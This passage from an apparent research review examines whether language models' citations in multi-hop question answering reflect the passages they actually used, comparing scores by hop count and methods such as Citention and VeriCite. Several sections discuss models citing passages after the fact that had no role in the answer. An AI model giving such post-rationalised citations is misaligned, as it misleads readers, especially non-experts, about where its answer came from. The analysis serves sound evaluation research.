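Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got much lower rates. The model cited the passage containing the planted phrase for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues used, and for 2.9% on a set of questions about web pages. They scored every claim, whether or not the phrase reappeared. They also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original citation and could not be cited alongside it. The gap between 57% and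 14% therefore reflects differences in method as well as model.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* investigated what makes Llama-3.1-8B cite a document by swapping the model's internal activations between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. Citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same entity. The model's internal state when it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes.

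### How far this carries over to multi-hop questions

The questions in Natural Questions are mostly single-hop, so neither the 57% nor the 14% can be applied to chains. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document supports the claim and causally influenced it. This definition needs adjusting for chains. In the Floris example, neither passage supports the claim alone, so an evaluator would have to ask whether the two support it together and whether each influenced it.

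The answer can also be partly faithful. A model might remember that Floris's mother was Matilda, then read her father's name in the passage on Matilda. If it cites both gold passages, only the citation to the Matilda passage reflects what it used.

Post-rationalisation could help explain why models omit upstream passages, because a model that chooses citations by matching the words of its answer would tend to pass over the passage on Floris. Matching on the entity in the question, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* describes, would favour that passage. The study examined the mechanism with one document and one single-fact question at a time, so its results don't show which kind of matching has more influence when a model chooses among twenty passages.

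### Telling use from citation

Citation scores can be misleading about whether a model read the evidence. In the table, one model read both gold passages but cited badly, while the other cited perfectly without reading either.

| What the model did | Citation F1 | Likely effect of removing the passage on Floris |
|---|---|---|
| Used both gold passages, but cited the one on Matilda and an article on Floris V | 0.5 | The answer changes |
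| Remembered the answer, then cited both gold passages | 1 | The answer stays the same |

*The Deterministic Horizon* gives a formula for the removal test. The influence of a passage d on a claim c is

Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed),

where Pr is the probability that the model makes the claim. A large difference is good evidence that the passage mattered, whether or not the model cited it. A difference near zero is harder to interpret. If another passage repeats the fact, or the model also remembers it, the answer will survive the removal even if the model had been reading it from d.

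Changing a fact in a passage avoids some of this. Suppose a researcher edits the passage on Matilda so that her father is an invented duke. If the model then names that duke, it is using the passage. If it still answers "Henry I", it is probably relying on memory or another source. To test whether the model uses the upstream passage, the researcher could give Floris a different mother, whose father appears elsewhere in the input, and see whether the answer changes to that man.

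Even then, an unchanged answer isn't conclusive because, as Wallat and colleagues point out, a model may switch to other evidence or to memory when a document is altered. They left this test to future work because it requires a better view of the model's internal decisions.

*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also found that programs that judge whether a set of passages is sufficient to answer a question can detect edits to the set without following the chain of evidence. Removing a passage makes the set less relevant to the question, and replacing a name makes a passage read slightly oddly. On 2,214 pairs of intact and broken HotpotQA chains, a program that measured only how predictable each passage's wording was scored 0.997 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance.

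Their remedy is a control in which the edit leaves the chain intact. For the Floris question, a researcher would replace "Matilda" with another name in both passages, then compare the result with replacing it only in the passage that names her father. The first edit should leave the answer unchanged, while the second breaks the link between the passages. If a model reacts equally to both, it may be reacting to the editing itself rather than the broken link. Han and colleagues didn't test citations, but the same control could be used in an experiment that did.

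### When support is enough

A reader who only wants to verify an answer could argue that how the model reached it doesn't matter. If the passages on Floris and Matilda establish that Henry I was the grandfather, they support the answer even if the model remembered it and found them later.

That seems right for a reader who opens the cited passages, can judge them, and finds support for every hop in them. Such a reader is better off with complete citations to passages the model never used than with incomplete citations to passages it did use, like the single citation to the paragraph on bonobos.

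Many readers don't check, though, and some can't. *How Do LLMs Cite?* argues that the promise of verification matters most to people who rely on AI but lack the expertise to assess the documents. They may trust an answer because a reputable source appears beside it, and that trust is misplaced if the source had nothing to do with the answer. Wallat and colleagues make a similar argument, but say researchers still need to measure how misleading citations affect trust.

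Citing passages that support the answer is also not enough when the sources disagree. A model that starts from its answer and searches for supporting passages may leave out a passage that contradicts it. Every citation would support the answer, but the reader would not learn that the sources disagree.

Answering from memory also creates a risk for the people who run a system. If a company updates the refund policy in its documents, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old rule. Checking only whether the citation supported the answer would not have revealed this risk before the update, because the citation did support the answer then.

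## What happens to answers and citations as hops are added

Each added hop gives the model one more fact to find and one more passage to cite, so answers and citations should both get worse, though the gap between them may not widen. Huang and colleagues tested this most directly by scoring answers and citations on the same MuSiQue questions, grouped by number of hops. They supplied every gold passage, so a failed search can't explain a missing citation.

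### Scores at two, three and four hops

The table covers Qwen2.5-7B and three copies that Huang and colleagues trained to answer and cite, using different mixes of distractors.

| Model | Answer F1, 2 hops | Answer F1, 3 hops | Answer F1, 4 hops | Citation F1, 2 hops | Citation F1, 3 hops | Citation F1, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.94 | 23.09 | 21.65 | 29.46 | 22.62 | 17.80 |
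| Trained with all distractors | 48.95 | 44.94 | 39.22 | 70.47 | 63.84 | 48.23 |
| Trained with gradually more distractors | 52.04 | 45.53 | 39.74 | 74.38 | 67.08 | 52.74 |
| Trained with few distractors, then all | 57.03 | 54.11 | 51.16 | 76.27 | 67.51 | 50.94 |

Answer F1 and citation F1 both fall with each added hop in all four models. The untrained model lost 7.3 points of answer F1 and 11.7 points of citation F1 between two hops and four. The last model in the table, which has the best overall scores, lost 5.9 points on answers and 25.3 on citations.

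Most of the drop in the trained models' citation scores came between three and four hops. The best model's citation score fell 8.8 points from two to three hops and another 16.6 from three to four, while its answer score fell about 3 points each time. Its answer F1 was still the highest at each hop count, but the model trained with gradually more distractors scored slightly higher on four-hop citations. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' statement that the best model has the highest F1 scores at each hop count.

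A growing number of distractors can't explain the fall. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 passages, so a two-hop question has 18 distractors and a four-hop question has 16. A model that cited all 20 passages would score better on longer chains, with a citation F1 of 0.18 at two hops and 0.33 at four.

### Does the gap widen?

The next table gives two gaps for each model: the points it lost between two and four hops, and how far its citation F1 was above or below its answer F1.

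| Model | Answer points lost | Citation points lost | Citations minus answers, 2 hops | Citations minus answers, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.3 | 11.7 | +0.5 | −3.9 |
| Trained with all distractors | 9.7 | 22.2 | +21.5 | +9.0 |
| Trained with gradually more distractors | 12.3 | 21.6 | +22.3 | +13.0 |
| Trained with few distractors, then all | 5.9 | 25.3 | +19.2 | −0.2 |

As hops were added, citation scores fell by more points than answer scores in every model, from 1.6 times as many in the untrained model to 4.3 times as many in the best one. Citation scores also fell more as a percentage of their two-hop level. They fell 40% in the untrained model and 29% to 33% in the trained models.

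Citation scores fall faster than answer scores in all four models as hops are added, but only the untrained model has a widening gap and ends up with citations scoring clearly below its answers. The trained models' citation scores start about 20 points above their answer scores, so the faster fall narrows the gap. For the best model, it shrinks from 19 points to about zero.

The best model scores 51 on both answers and citations at four hops, but the two metrics measure different things, so the match isn't good news. If every item were wholly right or wholly wrong, the model's averages would be consistent with the answer and the citations both being right on 33% to 57% of two-hop questions and 2% to 51% of four-hop questions.

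The scores also cover every question, including those the models answered wrongly, so they mix citation failure with response failure. Longer chains produce more wrong answers, which tend to come with worse citations, but this probably explains little of the fall in citation scores. Buchmann and Gurevych's results for Qwen3-32B imply that its citation recall was about 30 points higher on questions it answered correctly than on the others. If the same difference held here, the best model's extra wrong answers would explain less than 2 of the 25 points it lost on citations.

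The rest of the loss could still be concentrated among the wrong answers. Citation scores for the correctly answered questions at each number of hops would show whether it is, but the table doesn't report them separately.

### Why citations could fall faster

Simple models of citing help show what could produce these numbers. They are calculations from assumptions, not findings about how language models behave.

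Suppose a model cites each of a question's n gold passages with probability p, independently of the others. On average it cites np of them, so

average recall = np / n = p

probability of citing all n = pⁿ.

If a model cites each needed passage independently with probability p = 0.8, average recall is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the share of questions with complete citations falls from 0.64 at two hops to 0.51 at three and 0.41 at four. A reader who needs every link would find the longer answers much harder to check.

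This model can't explain a fall in average recall. For that, some passages must be less likely to get a citation than others, and Buchmann and Gurevych found that upstream passages are. Let a be the probability that the model cites the answer-bearing passage and u the probability that it cites any given upstream passage. Then

average recall = (a + (n − 1)u) / n = u + (a − u) / n.

A longer chain has more upstream passages but still only one answer-bearing passage, so recall falls towards u. With a fixed at 0.95 and u at 0.6, recall is 0.78 at two hops, 0.72 at three and 0.69 at four.

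That decline is still small compared with the 25 points of citation F1 that the best model lost, so something else probably gets worse as well. The model may be less likely to recognise passages further from the answer, or may cite more distractors.

It may also stop citing too soon. If a model always cites exactly two passages, its recall can't exceed 2/n. Even if both citations are gold, so that precision is 1, citation F1 is at most

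2 × 1 × (2/n) / (1 + 2/n) = 4 / (2 + n),

which is 1 at two hops, 0.8 at three and 0.667 at four.

This habit would be understandable, since Huang and colleagues say that the vast majority of questions in their three datasets have two hops. The data only partly support it. Multiplying the best model's two-hop score by these ceilings predicts 61.0 at three hops and 50.8 at four. The actual scores were 67.5 and 50.9, so the prediction is almost exact at four hops but 6.5 points too low at three. For the untrained model, the predictions are 23.6 and 19.6, and the actual scores were 22.6 and 17.8. Perhaps the trained models often gave a third citation but seldom a fourth. The average number of citations at each number of hops would show whether that is right.

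Answers are partly protected from these effects because a shortcut that finds only the last passage, which contains the answer, can still get full answer F1. In citation F1, that passage accounts for only half of recall at two hops and a quarter at four.

### When the system has to find the passages

Citation accuracy falls even more steeply with added hops when the system has to search for its evidence. Akarsu and colleagues compared retrieval systems, using GPT-5.4 to write the answers, and report citation F1 by number of hops for 200 MuSiQue questions. They label the groups "1-hop", "2-hop" and "3+-hop" to match their requirements questions, but the MuSiQue questions in those groups have two, three and four hops, so the table uses the actual hop counts.

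| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.742 | 0.415 | 0.277 |
| Repeated search with access to links | 0.457 | 0.296 | 0.249 |
| Graph retrieval | 0.841 | 0.632 | 0.463 |
| Graph retrieval, with links between distractors too | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Plain retrieval lost nearly two-thirds of its score between two hops and four. The best model in Huang and colleagues' test started at almost the same level, 76 out of 100, and lost a third. The two studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but missed retrieval is an obvious possible explanation for the larger drop. Plain retrieval gives GPT-5.4 only five passages, and a search that starts from the question tends to miss passages at the end of a chain, which the model then can't cite correctly.

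Graph retrieval suffers less from this, as expected, because it follows links between passages. But the links initially joined only gold passages, which gave it an unfair advantage. This advantage mattered most on the longest questions, where adding links between distractors roughly halved its lead over plain retrieval.

Missed retrieval doesn't explain the whole decline. In the original test, graph retrieval found 87% of the gold passages on average. Even if every missed passage had belonged to a four-hop question, GPT-5.4 would have received more than 60% of the gold passages for those questions. Citing exactly those passages would have given an F1 of at least 0.6, well above the actual 0.463. So on some questions, GPT-5.4 must have left out gold passages it had received, or cited distractors.

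Citation quality fell steeply in these results, even with a model much stronger than Qwen2.5-7B. Akarsu and colleagues did not report answer accuracy, so their results don't measure the gap between answers and citations.

The shape of the decline also depends on the documents. On the requirements questions, plain retrieval scored 0.757 at one hop and 0.712 at two, but only 0.089 at three or more, a drop that a test limited to one- and two-hop questions would have missed.

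### Research papers and contracts

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 6,211 questions, each about a single scientific paper. "Lookup" questions can be answered from one passage, while multi-hop questions need evidence from at least two distant sections, for instance to compare a result with a baseline stated elsewhere in the paper.

The score, "section coverage", is the share of required sections from which the model cites an acceptable passage. A section can have several acceptable passages, and citing any one of them is enough, so fewer valid citations are marked wrong for lacking a gold label.

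Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered a sample of 100 questions. On lookup questions, most covered nearly all the required sections. On multi-hop questions, coverage ranged from 0.542 to 0.958, so the weakest model missed almost half of the required sections. Yet a model judge gave even the lowest-scoring model 4.417 out of 5 for factual accuracy on these questions.

ResearchQA's "citation accuracy" also varied more across models on multi-hop questions. Every model scored at least 0.703 on lookup questions, while multi-hop scores ranged from 0.444 to 0.821. But this metric only checks that the quoted text appears in the paper, so a model can score perfectly by quoting real sentences unrelated to its claim.

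There are reasons to be cautious about all of these numbers. The sample was split among four types of question, so the multi-hop averages are based on a few dozen questions at most. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, a Gemini model judged the answers, and Gemini models were among those tested. The results also don't separate two sections from three or more, so they can't show whether performance keeps falling as hops are added.

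A study of legal contracts seems at first to contradict the pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, generated questions from chains of facts in contracts and used them to train Qwen3-32B. The table gives answer F1 on one of their two test sets, which has more than 21,000 questions.

| Length of chain | Before training | After training |
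|---|---|---|
| 3 hops | 21.61 | 37.32 |
| 4 or 5 hops | 21.63 | 38.13 |
| 6 or more hops | 21.69 | 39.35 |

Scores barely change as hops are added, and after training they even rise a little. This is unlikely to be chance, given the large number of questions.

This test is weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning, however, because the model had no passages to read. Another language model wrote the reference answers, and Chen and colleagues warn that scoring by word overlap can favor longer answers and repeated legal terms. They also joined facts into chains by similarity without checking that each hop was necessary, so a six-hop question may be no harder than a three-hop one.

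The citations in the same study were almost all wrong. Training taught the model to end its answers with something that looked like a citation, and the share of answers containing one rose from 54% to 89%. But the answers cited under 3% of the gold evidence both before and after training. When Chen and colleagues added retrieved contract clauses to the prompt, the share of answers with any citation fell to about 8%. They did not report evidence recall by chain length, but recall this low would have little room to fall.

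Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, found a milder decline when they identified sources from the model's attention instead of asking it for citations. Attention heads are components that control which parts of the input the model draws on, and their method selects the text to which one of these heads gives the most weight during the answer. For Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, the F1 of the selected text was 0.59 at one hop, 0.51 at two, 0.53 at three, 0.50 at four and 0.43 at five.

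HotpotQA questions need only two paragraphs, so these hop counts can't refer to gold passages and may refer to supporting sentences instead. The groups also differ in size, especially above two hops. At most, the result suggests that finding sources gets harder as questions require more evidence, even when the model doesn't have to write the citations itself.

### What else changes with the number of hops

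Scores for two-hop and four-hop questions come from different sets of questions, and the four-hop set is small. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) used 1,246 two-hop, 757 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions from MuSiQue. Weighting Huang and colleagues' scores for each hop count by the same proportions gives almost exactly their overall scores, so probably only about 170 of their 1,000 questions had four hops.

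With groups of that size, the standard error of the difference between two-hop and four-hop scores could be as large as 4.4 points. The best model's 25-point loss on citations is far too big to be sampling error. Its 6-point loss on answers might be sampling error, and so might the untrained model's 3.9-point citation deficit at four hops, the only clear deficit in the table.

Accuracy also depends on where the gold passages appear in the input. Zhang and colleagues gave models 18 passages in three blocks of six and varied which blocks held the gold passages. On two-hop questions, Ministral-8B gave the exact reference answer 29.7% of the time when both gold passages were in the first block and 18.7% when both were in the middle block. With one gold passage in each of these blocks, accuracy was 21.5%, closer to the worse result. They call this the "weakest link effect" because accuracy seems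 to be limited by whichever passage the model is most likely to overlook.

On longer chains, moving one of four gold passages out of the first block also lowered the accuracy of all five models tested, by 2 to 9 points.

The effect puts long chains at a disadvantage even if the passages are in random order, because each added hop requires another passage that could land where the model overlooks it. The chance that all the gold passages land in the first six of 18 positions is about 10% for two passages, 2.5% for three and 0.5% for four. Zhang and colleagues measured only answers, but a model is unlikely to cite a passage that it has overlooked.

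Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling models which two passages contained the evidence. When the evidence was in the middle or last block, this hint raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 8 points with reasoning off and about 5 with it on, which suggests that the reasoning model was already finding more of the evidence unaided. They tested reasoning only on two-hop questions, so its effect on longer chains is unknown.

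Input length is easier to rule out. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) varied the number of hops and the context length separately. At the shortest length, answer F1 fell from 0.98 at one hop to 0.57 at two when the model answered directly, but was 1.00 at both when it wrote out its reasoning first. Averaged over all lengths, though, F1 with written reasoning still fell from 0.96 at one hop to 0.81 at two and 0.63 at three.

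With newer models, answer accuracy starts to fall at higher hop counts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents from six laboratories, found that all six answered every two-hop question correctly in its easier condition. Accuracy was generally lowest at four and five hops. In the harder condition, Anthropic's Fable scored 68.0% at four hops and 71.4% at five. These scores measure only answers, so they don't show whether citations have improved as much.

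Question type is the hardest confound to remove. When Zhang and colleagues supplied only the gold passages, four of their five models did better on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored 41.6% at two hops, 37.7% at three and 48.2% at four. If the groups differed only in hop count, accuracy should have kept falling. MuSiQue's four-hop questions may have answers that are easier to extract or to match exactly. This could also be one reason answer F1 falls less than citation F1 in Huang and colleagues' results.

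A cleaner test would keep the answer fixed and change only the number of hops. MuSiQue allows this because each of its long questions contains shorter ones. The four-hop question about Napoleon could be cut to three hops ("When did Napoleon occupy the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died?") or two ("When did Napoleon occupy the city where Maria Theresa died?"). The answer is 1805 each time, the same passage contains it, and the model could receive the same 20 passages in the same order. Any difference in scores would then come from the added hops, apart from small effects of the wording.

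## Choosing citations during or after answering

A model can leave more upstream passages uncited when the chain is longer, but a system can recover some of the missing citations without retraining the model. In most of the tests so far, the model wrote its citations along with its answer. A retriever could instead search for supporting passages after the answer is finished, or a program could measure how much attention weight the model gave each passage.

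### Three ways to pick the passages

When a model writes its own citations, the prompt asks for passage numbers and the model generates them like any other text. This takes a single pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that it depends on the model following the prompt's format. Asking for citations can also change the answer, because the model writes both in one text. The citations may still be unfaithful, since answering and citing can be partly separate processes inside the model.

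A retriever works on a finished answer, so it can change only the citations. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a typical version of this method as a baseline. A model answers the question, a program splits the answer and the passages into sentences, and the retriever searches for passage sentences that match the answer in wording or meaning. The retriever is not given information about what the model used, so this method can improve support but not faithfulness.

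For a multi-hop question, the answer alone is a poor search query because it rarely retrieves the passages that support the earlier hops. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore search with the question and the answer together.

The third method uses attention heads. As the model generates each token of the answer, every head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens that came before. For a head d and a passage s, the score is

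M(d, s) = (1 / |r|) × Σ(i) Σ(j) A(d, i, j),

where |r| is the number of tokens in the answer and A(d, i, j) is the weight from answer token i to passage token j. The score is the total weight that an average answer token puts on the passage. A weighted average over all the heads then gives one score per passage.

Buchmann and Gurevych tried three ways to weight the attention heads. The first treats all heads equally, and the second keeps only the 16 or 32 heads that best picked out relevant passages on training examples. The third, AT2, learns weights that make the score predict how much the answer's probability changes when the passage is removed. None of them changes the answer. All three need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with closed models. They also usually need an extra pass through the model, because fast implementations of attention don't expose the attention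 weights.

### Citention: adding the scores together

Buchmann and Gurevych built Citention to combine the three kinds of evidence. The model's own citation gets a score equal to the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, and a passage that the model didn't cite gets 0. The attention methods and two retrievers, BM25 and Dragon, supply the other scores. The combined score is

M(s) = w₁M₁(s) + w₂M₂(s) + … + b,

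and the system cites the k passages with the highest totals. A linear model learns the weights w and the constant b from training questions, separately for each language model and dataset. The language model itself doesn't change, and neither does its answer.

Here is how this could work for the Floris question, with invented scores and every weight set to 1.

| Passage | Model's own citation | Attention | Retriever | Total |
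|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matilda of Brabant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Floris de Voogd | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Floris V | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A bridge in Belgium | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model cited only the passage on Matilda, but the retriever's score moves the passage on Floris into second place. With k = 3, the system cites both gold passages and the distractor on Floris V.

The combination improved citations for all six models tested on CiteControl, the benchmark that showed which passages models omit. The table gives recall on the MuSiQue questions that each model answered correctly.

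| Model | Model's own citations | Attention (AT2) | Retriever (Dragon) | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.1 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.1 | 66.4 | 71.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.9 | 64.8 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 67.2 | 73.8 | 85.4 |

These gains probably overstate what a working system would achieve. Here k is the number of gold passages plus one, which can't be known without the gold labels. Citention always cites k passages, while the models had to choose how many to cite. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B left out a gold passage, they gave on average 1.3 citations too few, so some of the improvement must come from citing more passages.

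Recall also doesn't penalize the extra citation. With n gold passages and n + 1 citations, citation F1 can't exceed 2n / (2n + 1), which is 0.8 for a two-hop question. A fairer test would have the system stop adding citations when scores fall below a minimum, and would report precision as well.

### Why the retriever finds upstream passages

For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue, attention helped most with the answer-bearing passage, while the retriever Dragon was best at finding upstream passages. Buchmann and Gurevych attribute this difference to the fact that only the retrievers receive the question. For example, the question and the upstream passage both name Floris de Voogd, but an attention score starts from the tokens of the answer, which names only Henry.

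Shared words can't be the whole explanation, since MuSiQue's distractors contain about as many of the question's words as the upstream passages do. BM25, which matches words, found only about half of the gold passages. Dragon, which compares meanings, found 71% to 75%, so it seems to use information about the question that word matching misses.

Both retrievers had higher recall for passages three steps before the end of the chain than for passages two steps before it. Only four-hop questions have a passage three steps back, and it is always the first link, the one closest to the question. Passages in the middle of a long chain may be harder to retrieve because their subject appears in neither the question nor the answer.

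Most of the improvement doesn't require attention scores. Combining the model's own citations with the two retrievers gave Qwen3-8B a recall of 82.4, and adding attention scores raised it by 1.5 points. On NeoQA, all three Qwen3 models did better without them. The version without attention scores might also work with a closed model if its interface provides token probabilities.

Choosing citations by attention works poorly when the answer contains little information. On BoolQ-M, where the answer is "yes" or "no", weighting the attention heads equally found the right passage for Qwen3-32B only 15% of the time, though the model's own citation was almost always right. Attention scores also improved when Buchmann and Gurevych excluded the model's written reasoning from the calculation, presumably because the answer tokens otherwise attend to the reasoning instead of the passages.

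### New tasks and faithfulness

The combination was less successful outside CiteControl. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific articles, an automatic judge checked whether the two top-ranked paragraphs supported the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they supported it 46.3% of the time with the model's own citations, 65.1% with the combination and 67.9% with AT2 alone.

Buchmann and Gurevych refitted the combination weights for the new tasks (the head weights still came from CiteControl), but they used the same weights for every question, which they identify as the problem. In QASPER, attention is a good guide for questions answered by a phrase from the article but a poor one for yes-or-no questions, so no single set of weights suits both. On the other new task, summarizing government reports, the methods mostly succeeded on the same statements, so combining them could add little.

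Citention improves support, but there is no evidence that it improves faithfulness. AT2 estimates a passage's influence on the answer, but on CiteControl the combined weights reward finding gold passages whether or not the model used them. Faizan and Alharthi describe MIRAGE, a method designed for faithfulness that looks for shifts in the model's output probabilities, as more faithful than prompting a model to cite. *Cited but Unused* (2026) argues that removal tests, which delete text, only weakly distinguish answers taken from the passages from answers taken from memory. This limit is relevant to AT2 because it learns from deletions.

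### Citing during and after generation

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing during and after answering on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B for seven of its eight methods. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that only add a retrieval step. In the table, "correctness" is the paper's term for citation F1, and "coverage" is the share of reference citations that appear in the response.

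| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.319 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.620 |
| LongBench-Cite | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.577 | 0.780 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.282 | 0.272 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.769 | 0.671 | 0.702 | 0.754 |

Citing after answering gave higher coverage on all four datasets but lower correctness on three. The trade-off was sharper for the more elaborate methods on FEVER, where citing during generation scored 0.937 on correctness and 0.272 on coverage, while citing afterwards scored 0.766 and 0.744. On ALCE, however, the elaborate method that cites afterwards scored higher on both measures.

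The trade-off is hard to interpret because coverage, as defined, sounds almost identical to citation recall. Yet on LongBench-Cite, citing after answering raised coverage from 0.577 to 0.780 while recall fell from 0.171 to 0.088. One outlier also skews the averages. A method that cites after answering, without retrieval, scored 0.881 for correctness on ALCE, far above any other method there, but no more than 0.212 on the other datasets.

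Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after answering for high-stakes uses, partly because two annotators with library experience found that the sources supported every claim in 78% of those responses, compared with 69% for citing during generation. They call this "answer correctness", but it measures citation support, and adding citations to a finished draft can't correct a wrong answer.

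Retrieval made a bigger difference than timing. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citations written during generation from 0.272 to 0.769. None of the results are specifically about multi-hop questions.

### VeriCite: checking statements before the final answer

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, combine the two timings and add an entailment check. They use TRUE, the entailment model behind ALCE's scores, in a process with three stages:

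1. The model answers from five retrieved passages, with citations. TRUE then checks each statement against all of its cited passages joined together, and VeriCite discards the statements that fail.
2. The model considers each passage separately and decides whether it helps with the question. If so, it answers from that passage alone, and TRUE checks each resulting statement against the passage. A statement that passes receives a citation to that passage.
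3. The model merges the surviving statements into a final answer and reuses their citations.

VeriCite's last stage rewrites the text, so it can change the answer as well as the citations. The table compares VeriCite with ordinary prompting, in which the same model answers and cites in one pass. The answer score is the percentage of reference answers that appear word for word in the output.

| Model | HotpotQA answers | HotpotQA citation F1 | MuSiQue answers | MuSiQue citation F1 |
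|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43.6 → 42.4 | 35.8 → 45.7 | 12.2 → 8.4 | 17.3 → 21.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 40.0 → 39.4 | 45.9 → 64.0 | 6.6 → 7.4 | 15.6 → 29.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 47.6 → 47.0 | 40.5 → 50.8 | 14.4 → 12.2 | 23.0 → 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 → 49.4 | 42.6 → 52.9 | 12.6 → 14.8 | 21.8 → 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.4 → 54.4 | 41.7 → 50.7 | 16.0 → 16.2 | 20.6 → 30.8 |

Citation F1 rose in every case, while answers improved for some models and got worse for others. Llama3-8B lost almost a third of its correct MuSiQue answers.

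Qian and colleagues suspect the second stage, which, unlike the first, doesn't let the model combine passages. In the Floris question, the passage on Matilda doesn't mention Floris de Voogd, so a model reading it alone may decide that it doesn't help and drop it. The passage on Floris looks relevant but isn't enough to answer the question.

The entailment check improves citations but barely affects answers. When Qian and colleagues removed it with Llama3-8B on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9, while the answer score stayed at 41.6. If their citation scores come from TRUE, as ALCE's do, the same model filtered the system's statements and graded its citations, which would inflate the scores. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because using DeepSeek-R1 as the filter gave nearly the same citation F1 on 200 questions, 79.2 against 80.1.

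VeriCite improves support. Its second stage may also improve faithfulness a little, since the model writes each statement with only one passage in its context, but the model could still be drawing on memory.

### Chain-of-citation prompting

An earlier approach has the model cite a passage for each step of its reasoning, whereas chain-of-thought prompting asks for the steps without citations. In the main example in *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the model has to name the genre of the record label for the band that played the Crush Tour. It writes that Bon Jovi performed on the tour, that the band's label is Island Records and that the label's genre is jazz, citing a different passage for each step.

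This should suit upstream passages, because each step names the entities in its own passage.

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in whether citing would improve the answers. The table shows the percentage that exactly matched the reference.

| Model and dataset | Answer only | Chain of thought | Chain of citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, MuSiQue | 15.8 | 36.2 | 37.0 |
| ChatGPT, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 46.2 | 55.2 | 55.4 |
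| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 51.0 | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude-instant, MuSiQue | 26.2 | 26.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude-instant, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.0 | 40.8 | 53.4 |
| Claude-instant, HotpotQA | 54.4 | 20.2 | 54.2 |

For ChatGPT, nearly all the improvement came from writing out the reasoning, and adding citations contributed less than 2 points. Citations helped Claude-instant more, partly because ordinary chain-of-thought prompting had made it worse. Both models are long out of date.

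A stricter version, chain-of-quote, also requires the model to copy a few words from each passage. It usually scored slightly lower, and a quote doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim. In the Crush Tour example, the words quoted for the record label are the start of a sentence about an album and don't mention Island Records.

There is less evidence about the citations themselves. Li and colleagues report citation precision and recall only for a model they trained. However, they also had ChatGPT write chain-of-quote reasoning for 5,000 MuSiQue questions, and 1,358 of the results passed a filter that required correct answers, correct citations and quotes of reasonable length. Wrong answers were the most common fault.

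*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) suggests that asking models for evidence doesn't make their citations as accurate as their answers. On MultiHop-RAG, the share of correct answers was 50 to 74 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than the share with both the answer and the evidence correct. Models often cited only one of the two hops. The paper also reports that having to cite can improve the answer, which it calls a "citation-as-scaffold effect". Li and colleagues didn't test whether citing each step also makes citations more faithful.

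### How much text one citation should cover

All of these methods also depend on the size of the unit the system cites. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models to answer 585 questions with citations to those chunks. The models saw the same text each time. A judge model scored the citations for each statement, and the researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text.

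The table gives citation F1 for Llama-3.3-70B on the HotpotQA questions.

| Total sentences cited | 1-sentence chunks | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 0.524 | 0.380 | 0.516 | – | – | – |
| 8–15 | 0.389 | 0.561 | 0.510 | 0.482 | – | – |
| 16–31 | – | 0.315 | 0.602 | 0.565 | 0.459 | – |
| 32–63 | – | – | 0.377 | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.467 |

Single sentences, the smallest chunks, did best in the first of the four rows but worst in the other three. One likely reason for the poor results is that a sentence often depends on its neighbours. In an example about Alberic III, one sentence names him and another states the family relationship, but the model cited only the one that names him.

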